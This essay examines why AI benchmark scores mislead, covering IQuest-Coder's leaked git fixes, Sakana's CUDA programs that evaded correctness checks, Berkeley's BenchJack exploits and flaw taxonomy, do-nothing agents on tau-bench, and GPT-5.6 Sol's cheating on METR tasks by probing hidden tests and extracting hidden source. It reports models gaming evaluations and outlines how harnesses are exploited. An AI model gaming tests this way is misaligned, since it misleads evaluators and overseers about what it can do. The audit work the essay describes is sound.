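Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score could reveal differences between models that tie on the full benchmark. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 Verified tasks, but one solves 31 of the 82 faulty tasks and the other solves none. Both score 80% on the full benchmark, but on the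 418 remaining tasks, the first scores 88% and the second 96%.

### IQuest-Coder and the answers in the repository

On January 1, 2026, IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Chinese hedge fund Ubiquant, released the IQuest-Coder-V1 family of coding models. The lab reported that a model with 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. That was slightly above Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%, a remarkable result for a fairly small model from a little-known lab.

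IQuestLab had published the transcripts of its test runs, and outsiders soon discovered from them that the model had looked up some of the fixes it was supposed to write. Git, the system programmers use to record every change to a project, keeps this history in a hidden folder named `.git`. In IQuestLab's test environment, that folder still held changes from after the date of each task, including the fixes.

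IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a technical review that appeared three days after the release. The review attributes the error to outdated copies of the test environment. IQuestLab's model page now lists 76.2% and links to a clarification about the model's performance.

The leak began with SWE-bench. On the forum Hacker News, a member of the SWE-bench team called it "a classic bug" and said the team had thought its code removed the later history. Another member said it seemed to affect only recent models, which may be why nobody noticed sooner. Older models had the same folder but apparently didn't search it. The team had already fixed the environment when IQuestLab ran its test, but IQuestLab was using old copies.

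In a later Hacker News discussion, several people assumed IQuestLab had made an honest mistake, because a lab that meant to cheat probably wouldn't publish the evidence. Others pointed out that IQuestLab could have caught the problem by reading some of the transcripts.

Copied answers can also get into the results without any action by a model. SWE-bench (2025) describes a check for submitted fixes that exactly match the gold patches. In one submission, a batch of 1,736 fixes matched at an extremely high rate, while the rest looked normal. Most likely, someone had accidentally included the gold patches in the file. Some exact matches are normal, since a short fix may have only one obvious form. The team considered a 1.7% match rate in another submission unremarkable.

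The 5.2-point correction to IQuest-Coder's score amounts to 26 tasks. Part of that could be ordinary variation between runs, and the model may have looked up fixes for other tasks that it could have solved anyway. More notably, the score fell so little that the model, at 76.2%, was still only a point behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much better-known commercial model.

The correction removed one artifact but doesn't rule out contamination. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* that they trained the models on the history of changes in code repositories, which is also where SWE-bench's answers come from. They say they filtered out overlaps with common benchmarks, but a filter that looks for copies of benchmark tasks could miss the same fix in a later version of the project.

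Results on other tests are mixed. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the 40-billion-parameter model scored 51.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.0%. On the newer Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 33.0% and Sonnet 50.0%. This gap could mean that exposure to older benchmarks raised its scores on them, or that it is worse at the newer tasks.

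## Program speedups and perfect scores without work

A speedup has no upper limit, unlike a benchmark score, which cannot exceed 100%, so a faulty evaluation can produce an absurdly large one. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that supposedly made common operations on graphics processors (GPUs) run 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, people found that some of the system's programs had bypassed the check that their results were correct.

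### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes operations written in PyTorch, a software library for building AI models, and rewrites them in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Several language models propose faster versions, a test harness checks whether they are correct and times them, and the best correct versions serve as examples for the next round. The system was tested on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 such operations. The median speedup was 1.34 times, but the paper reported speedups of 147 times for one kind of matrix multiplication and 381 times for instance normalization.

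Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that, before the announcement, Sakana threw out some early results because its system had cheated by reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. A Twitter user called main_horse then tested the published programs and helped identify another fault. Sakana admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

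Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common fault in which a program does no work, but the harness reads its answer from memory that still holds the original program's correct answer. The harness then records a correct result with a runtime near zero.

Sakana apologized, tightened its harness and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said the system had "cheated" and that the real improvement would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. In the revised paper, Lange and colleagues credit main_horse, discuss the cheating and describe other experiments on the matrix multiplication that had supposedly become 147 times faster. The best program in those experiments was about 4.4 times as fast as PyTorch, and many were slower.

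Sakana's method was well suited to finding faults in the harness. It generated about 30,600 programs, roughly 122 per operation, and favored the fastest ones that passed. If each program had a 1% chance of evading the check, about 71% of the operations would have at least one such program. It would usually win, because a program that does nothing runs very fast, and later rounds would then generate more programs like it.

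METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also found problems with about 40 of the benchmark's 250 tasks. In some, the correct output was always so close to zero that a program could pass without calculating it properly. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of Sakana's system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks, but only 1.49 times when the faulty tasks were left out. If 40 tasks were left out, their average speedup must have been nearly 10 times. Some programs reached false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The paper also introduces a stricter benchmark that tries each program on varied inputs.

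Nvidia researchers later reviewed Sakana's published programs for 59 of the KernelBench tasks and accepted programs for 52 of them, with an average speedup of 1.13 times (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*). This 13% improvement is near the bottom of the range Ha gave. The researchers were comparing Sakana's system with their own, but they used Sakana's timings.

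### Physical limits as a check

A GPU can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data, so every task has a minimum running time. The Stanford lab works this out for multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on Nvidia's H100 GPU, using 16-bit numbers:

- **Arithmetic.** The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so they take at least 0.14 milliseconds.
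- **Data.** The GPU has to read two matrices and write a third, about 100 megabytes in all. At 3.35 terabytes a second, that takes at least 0.03 milliseconds.

The GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the larger figure is the shortest possible runtime. If a program finishes in less than 0.14 milliseconds, something is wrong.

Suppose the existing program takes 0.20 milliseconds and the hardware allows no time below 0.14 milliseconds. The largest possible speedup is then 0.20/0.14, or about 1.4 times. A speedup of 10 times would mean finishing in 0.02 milliseconds, about seven times faster than the hardware allows, so an auditor can reject that claim without seeing the program.

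The calculation has to use the work the task requires, which can be much less than the original program does. Sakana's 147-fold speedup was for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which contain only zeros above the diagonal. Skipping those zeros removes about five sixths of the arithmetic, making the multiplication at most about six times faster. The new program would still have to do the remaining arithmetic about 25 times as fast as PyTorch. A less precise number format could account for part of that, but such a large gain on a heavily optimized operation should have raised doubts.

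Sakana also claimed a speedup of about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has only zeros off the diagonal. If the original program treats the diagonal matrix as a full one, it does 137 billion operations where 17 million would be enough. The speedup could then be real, but mostly because the original program was inefficient.

Most false speedups are too small for this check to catch. Hari and colleagues had AI agents write programs for 59 tasks, and calculated that the hardware allowed an average speedup of up to about 7.5 times. A program that skips part of the work and appears three times as fast can easily stay below that limit. They found that few of the cheating programs exceeded it, so they also had a language model review the code. One of their agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had an average speedup of 5.34 times. This fell to 2.85 times after they removed the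 cheating programs and those that merely called PyTorch's own functions.

GPT-5.2 wrote most of the programs that ignored their input and returned a stored answer, and weaker models rarely wrote them. This supports NIST's expectation that more capable models may find new ways to cheat. Instructions not to cheat did not work reliably. When the team gave them to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the number of cheating programs fell in two of four setups and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95.

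### The Berkeley audit

Sakana's system found faults while trying to make programs faster. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published the results of a deliberate search for such faults. The team built an agent to get the highest possible scores on eight well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general AI assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer.

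The team blamed poor isolation more than individual bugs. In many benchmarks, the model works in the same environment as the software that scores it, so it can interfere with the scoring.

### BenchJack

In May 2026 the same group described BenchJack, a tool that automates this kind of audit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, first studied past cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight types:

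| Type of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The model can change the environment in which the harness scores it |
| Answers supplied with the test | The model can reach the reference answers |
| Unsafe execution | The scoring software runs material that the model supplied |
| Manipulable AI judge | Text in an answer can influence the AI model that grades it |
| Weak text matching | An answer gets credit for superficial features, such as certain words |
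| Gaps in the scoring logic | The harness checks something easier than the task |
| Misplaced trust | The harness relies on reports, such as test results, that the model could alter |
| Excessive permissions | The model has access it doesn't need, such as unrestricted internet use |

They turned these into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Most are about the flaws in the table, and the last group covers whether the designers attacked their own benchmark before releasing it.

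BenchJack has an AI coding agent do a similar review in three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark works, including every point where the scoring software handles something the model controls. It then searches for the eight types of flaw and records where each one is and how serious it seems. Finally, it builds and runs an exploit, which is a way to get the highest score without doing the tasks. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model being tested. Running the exploit makes the results easier to trust, because a perfect score with no tasks solved is hard to dispute, whereas an AI reviewer can be wrong about a suspected flaw.

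The team ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. It built working exploits for all ten and got near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. OSWorld's 73% in April was therefore probably due to the limits of the earlier agent, not to the other tasks being secure.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of how wrong a score could be. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Dozens of single-task flaws might raise a score by a few points, whereas one that affects every task can raise it to 100%.

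Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, almost none of the original exploits worked. But a second BenchJack search found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Some benchmarks would need to be redesigned, for example by moving the scoring to a separate environment.

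The four benchmarks where repairs worked well were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After up to three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. Those two may still be exploitable, because the team used the same AI tool, Claude Code, for both the attacks and the repairs, and a different attacker might find exploits it missed.

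### Agents that do nothing

An agent can score surprisingly well without trying to exploit a flaw. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examines tau-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. The benchmark checks whether the agent leaves the company's database in the right state and, for some tasks, whether its reply contains certain information.

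In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that stops immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. An agent that output all the data scored 40% and 9.6% on the same tasks.

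Several capable models did worse than the agent that did nothing. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used 50 of the airline tasks, one agent scored 56% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30% with GPT-5 and 20% with OpenAI's o3. If 19 of those 50 tasks (38%) reward doing nothing, GPT-5, which passed 15 tasks in total, must have failed at least four of the 19. It may have changed bookings that it should have left alone.

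GPT-5 may have handled many bookings correctly that the do-nothing agent never attempted, so its score of 30% doesn't mean it was less capable than that agent. Separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that require a refusal would show the difference.

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires that only an agent with the ability under test can solve a task, and that a passing score means the agent completed it. Tau-bench fails the second requirement on any task that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Designers can find such tasks with little effort by running a do-nothing agent before release.

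### Whether published scores used these flaws

The fact that a benchmark can be exploited does not show that any published score came from exploiting it. The Berkeley team's agents were looking for flaws, while a model in an ordinary test is supposed to be solving the tasks. When NIST checked transcripts from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, it found only three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the solution online, one for o3, and none for at least nine other models.

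A model that used a flaw affecting every task would score close to 100%, so a model that scored 60% can't have used it throughout. It could still have used the flaw on the tasks it found hardest, and METR has caught models cheating on some tasks but not others. Cheating may also inflate a score by less than how often the model cheated would suggest. Wang and colleagues estimate that IQuest-Coder copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the code's history, but its score fell by only 5.2 points in the corrected test.

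To find out how much a published score is inflated, auditors have to examine what the models did. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,862 attempts at tasks from five coding benchmarks, of which 4,487 (50.6%) had passed the original tests. For each passing attempt, an AI agent looked for requirements that the code might violate and wrote new tests. The team kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and a second AI agent checked that each test enforced something the task required.

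The new tests rejected 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate to 33.2%. The rejected attempts include both cheating, such as code that corrupted a file to make it small enough to pass, and ordinary mistakes that the original tests had missed, so 34.4% is not the rate of cheating. The audit covered only attempts that had passed, so it could lower the success rate but not raise it. Correct code that the original tests had wrongly rejected, as many tests in SWE-bench Verified did, still counted as a failure.

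## METR's time horizons: one model, several scores

METR scores a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. A time horizon has no upper limit, so cheating can inflate it, much as flaws in Sakana's harness inflated program speedups. In June 2026, METR calculated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of test runs. They ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which it caught Sol cheating.

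### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. By 2026 METR was using 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, an average that suits quantities differing by multiples (1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

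Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable.

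Suppose a model passes 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are about 16 to 1, 4 to 1, even, and 1 to 4, so they fall to a quarter each time task length quadruples. A curve with β = 1 and h = 4 hours fits these results. The model's 50% time horizon is 4 hours, and its 80% time horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is 1 hour.

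The 4 hours in a 4-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 4-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

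### Why long horizons are unstable

Tasks that a model passes about half the time are the most informative about its horizon. For strong models these are long tasks, and METR had few of them. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, counts only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models that year. None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

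If a model still passes most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task it attempted, and METR has to extend the curve to estimate it. The table assumes a test whose longest tasks take 16 hours. The right-hand column uses a gentler slope, roughly the one METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon if β = 1 | Time horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
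| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 75% | 48 hours | 100 hours |
| 80% | 64 hours | 161 hours |
| 85% | 91 hours | 288 hours |
| 90% | 144 hours | 623 hours |

With 20 tasks of this length, passing one more would add 5 percentage points to the success rate. At 80%, that could raise the horizon from 161 hours to 288.

Running the same tasks more often would add little information, much less than adding new tasks, because a model's attempts at the same task usually all pass or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task. If the attempts had been independent, it would have happened in only about 60%.

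Claude Opus 4.6 was already near the top of the range in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts at random, so they reflect how much a score depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. The intervals are wide even in the middle of the range. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

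In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR research note from March 2026, Alexander Barry tested how much METR's other choices matter. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When Barry altered its record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. This happened because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there force a gentler slope, which reaches 50% at a longer task length.

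Barry also removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, which cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours. Contamination could cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always passed. Barry suspects that the drop merely shows how much a few tasks can matter.

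The human completion times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, for the same reason that top-ranked models have usually had some luck. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though Barry is very unsure of the figure.

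Most of the alternatives in Barry's note lower the horizons of recent models but keep them within METR's intervals. METR (2026) had re-estimated 14 models that January with different software and an enlarged set of tasks, and the new horizons also generally fell within the old intervals. The intervals are wide, but they seem to describe the uncertainty from ordinary causes fairly well. They do not cover uncertainty about whether a model passed a task legitimately.

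### GPT-5.6 Sol

In its report on Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review each suspicious attempt. It normally scores a confirmed case as a failure.

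METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent harness. On some tasks Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The three scores were:

| How METR treated detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
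|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

A made-up example helps explain such large gaps. Suppose a model attempts 100 16-hour tasks, passing 40 honestly, cheating on 30 and failing 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes it and 70% if it counts as success. With a slope of β = 0.6, the corresponding horizons are 8, 26 and 66 hours. Sol's scores were even further apart. Counting its cheats as successes put the horizon so far beyond the longest task that a small change in the success rate could move it by hundreds of hours.

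METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest was far outside the range of its tasks, and leaving out the cheats removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 11.3-hour figure depends on how many cheats METR caught and on the decision to count them all as failures. METR also believes its prompts and the exact wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a differently worded test might have given a different score.

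To judge Sol's abilities, METR instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. This is a sensible way to treat an implausible score, but an evaluator who relies on the trend when a measurement fails will be slow to recognize a model that really has broken from it. METR also depended on OpenAI for the other scores, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR states that it did not change its conclusions because of that review.

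GPT-5.4 had raised the same problem on a smaller scale a few months earlier. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, reports METR's preliminary figures as 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with exploits allowed. If those figures are right, allowing exploits raised GPT-5.4's score by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol. Both of GPT-5.4's scores were also below 16 hours, the range in which METR still trusted its tasks. METR, whose policy is to publish estimates it can stand behind, added GPT-5.4 to its public chart in April 2026 but did not add Sol. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart ended with Claude Mythos in May.

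### Whether cheating should count as failure

METR counts cheating as failure, so a model gets credit only for what it has demonstrated. The best reason for this rule is that a time horizon is supposed to indicate how a model would do on real work of a given length. A company that needs a new program has no hidden test suite containing the answers, so Sol's skill at extracting them wouldn't help. If evaluators counted exploits as successes, the models most prone to cheating would get the highest scores.

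But a model that cheats on a task may have been able to do it without cheating, and may have used the exploit because it was quicker. Marking every cheat as a failure assumes that the model would have failed all of those tasks, so it can underestimate the model's time horizon. METR measures horizons partly to warn of dangerous abilities, and for that purpose an underestimate can do more harm than an overestimate.

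The 11.3-hour score may have been too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that it put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Opus 4.6 was about four months older, and horizons had been growing quickly. But the intervals are so wide that the comparison is only suggestive.

Even 11.3 hours isn't quite a safe minimum. Any cheats that METR missed still count as successes and make the score too high. Cheats on very easy tasks could have the same effect even when METR catches them and counts them as failures, because failures on easy tasks can flatten the curve and lengthen the horizon, as they did for Opus 4.6.

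Leaving the cheats out amounts to assuming that, without cheating, the model would have passed those tasks as often as it passed comparable ones. In the example with 100 attempts, that means assuming that about 17 of the 30 cheated attempts would have succeeded honestly. If a model mostly cheats when it is stuck, the true number is lower.

An evaluator could replace these assumptions with evidence by closing the exploits and rerunning the affected tasks. This takes time, and the model may find new exploits, as BenchJack did after the first round of repairs to the benchmarks it attacked. Without a rerun, METR's usual rule is the best choice for a single headline number, provided that the evaluator also publishes the score with cheating counted as success. The two numbers together are still useful for GPT-5.4, but for Sol they are mainly a reason not to rely on either.

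### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its chart on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set, and others are more open-ended.

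Longer tasks reduce the need to extend the curve beyond the data. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than twice the 16 hours above which METR considered the old tasks unreliable. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the difference between Sol's lowest and highest scores equals over 16 months of progress.

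METR has had to estimate how long the longer tasks would take people, and Barry's analysis suggests that such estimates are less accurate than even a single timed attempt. Timing several experts on each task instead would be very expensive, because each expert would have to spend weeks on it.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks than on tasks with a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When human experts judge the work, models can't get the answer from a hidden test suite, but the experts' judgments are harder to reproduce than an automatic pass or fail.

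METR also uses evidence other than time horizons. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. One task is a very small sample, and a fault in it could mislead METR as easily as a fault in one of the old long tasks.

### Individual horizons and the long-term trend

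Uncertainty about individual models' horizons matters less for estimating the rate of progress. Kwa, West and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If METR had overstated all human task times by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be about seven months.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data, treating the time humans take on each task as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons changed much more, rising by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people who had attempted a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons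 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian examined another of METR's assumptions, that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for a model by the same amount. They estimated this relationship from the data instead, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30. Outside that range, the relationship is close to what METR assumed. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

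The new curve predicted models' results on unseen tasks better than METR's. It mostly changed the scores of models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and moved some of those scores outside METR's original confidence intervals. The strongest models' curves barely changed. Nguyen and Fithian did not test the growth trend and say they do not challenge it. But they see no reason to expect tasks beyond the current range to follow the same pattern, so extending the old chart may give the wrong idea of what a horizon of several weeks means.

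Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. In February, Moss (2026) had already calculated, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, that allowing for this cuts 80% time horizons to about a tenth of METR's figures. Barry's alternatives mostly raised the 80% horizons, so the two analyses differ even on the direction of the error. Moss found that the correction would still change forecasts of when models reach a given level by about a year at most.

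All of this holds only if the errors affect old and new models about equally. ErnestScribbler mentions a possible exception, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart suggests. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

Cheating could distort the trend in the other direction if newer models do more of it. Suppose a model released a year before Sol had a horizon of 1.4 hours and never cheated. Horizons would have doubled every four months if Sol's is 11.3 hours, but about every seven weeks if it is 270 hours.

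## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of many attempts

METR got several scores for one model by changing how it counted cheating. A developer can also get several scores by testing many versions of a model and then publish only the highest. That score will be too high on average, even if every version is equally good and every test is fair. In April 2025, researchers raised this problem about Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models. Earlier that month, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had come second in the ranking, while the version Meta released to the public came 32nd.

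### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a university research project. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, labeled only A and B. The visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

A simple average of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead gives each model a rating R, using a method called the Bradley-Terry model. On its scale, which resembles the one for chess players, the probability that model A beats model B is:

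P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)]

A model should beat an equally rated opponent half the time, an opponent rated 100 points lower 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower 91% of the time. Arena chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. This lets it compare two models that were never matched against each other, as long as other matches connect them.

Each rating also depends partly on luck because it is based on a limited number of votes. If a model faces equally strong opponents in 1,000 votes without ties, its share of wins has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it lists a model.

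### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In its April 2025 launch announcement for Llama 4, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on the Arena. That score put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But the version that people could download was different.

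Arena then added the downloadable version to its ranking, where it stood 32nd by April 12 (The Decoder, 2025). The Decoder also noted that many models had very close scores, so a large difference in rank can come from a modest difference in rating. The released model was not especially weak by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from many benchmarks, ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time.

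Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized to appeal to human voters. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes for public review and promised to update its policies. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. The spokesperson described the experimental model as a chat-optimized version that also performed well on the Arena.

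### How many versions Meta tested

At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena before the Llama 4 launch. The Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names, see the results privately and decide which model to release. The other models' scores never appeared in the ranking.

The team examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had removed the private tests from its published data, so the team also collected 5,864 comparisons directly from the site between January and March 2025. In each comparison, they asked both models who had made them. They attributed 27 code-named models to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. Including Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images, Meta had 43.

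These counts are estimates, because models sometimes misidentify their makers. They also cover the three months just before a major Meta release, so they may exaggerate how much more private testing Meta ordinarily does than its rivals.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer tests N versions that are all equally good. Each score is the same true rating plus random noise. Let F(x) be the probability that a single version scores below x. The highest score is below x only if all N versions score below x, which has probability F(x)^N if the noise is independent. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so high values are more likely for the best score than for a single one. Singh and colleagues show that the expected best score exceeds the true rating by:

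bias = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

The bias is positive for any N of 2 or more, unless there is no noise. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

If the noise follows a bell curve, the bias for 27 versions is 2.0 standard deviations. A quick check is to find the score that the highest of the 27 has an even chance of staying below. Each version must have a 0.5^(1/27), or 97.5%, chance of staying below that score, which puts the score about 1.95 standard deviations above the true rating.

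The table converts the bias into rating points, using the noise calculated above.

| Versions tested | Bias in standard deviations | Bias with 1,000 votes each | Bias with 3,000 votes each | Bias with 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
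| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

The first few extra versions add the most. If each version gets 1,000 votes, going from one version to ten adds 17 points, but going from 27 to 50 adds only 3. A limit on private testing would therefore have to be very low to remove most of the bias. The limit of three that Singh and colleagues suggest would still allow about 9 points of bias.

Testing the chosen version again on new votes removes the bias because, by regression to the mean, its expected score on those votes is its true rating.

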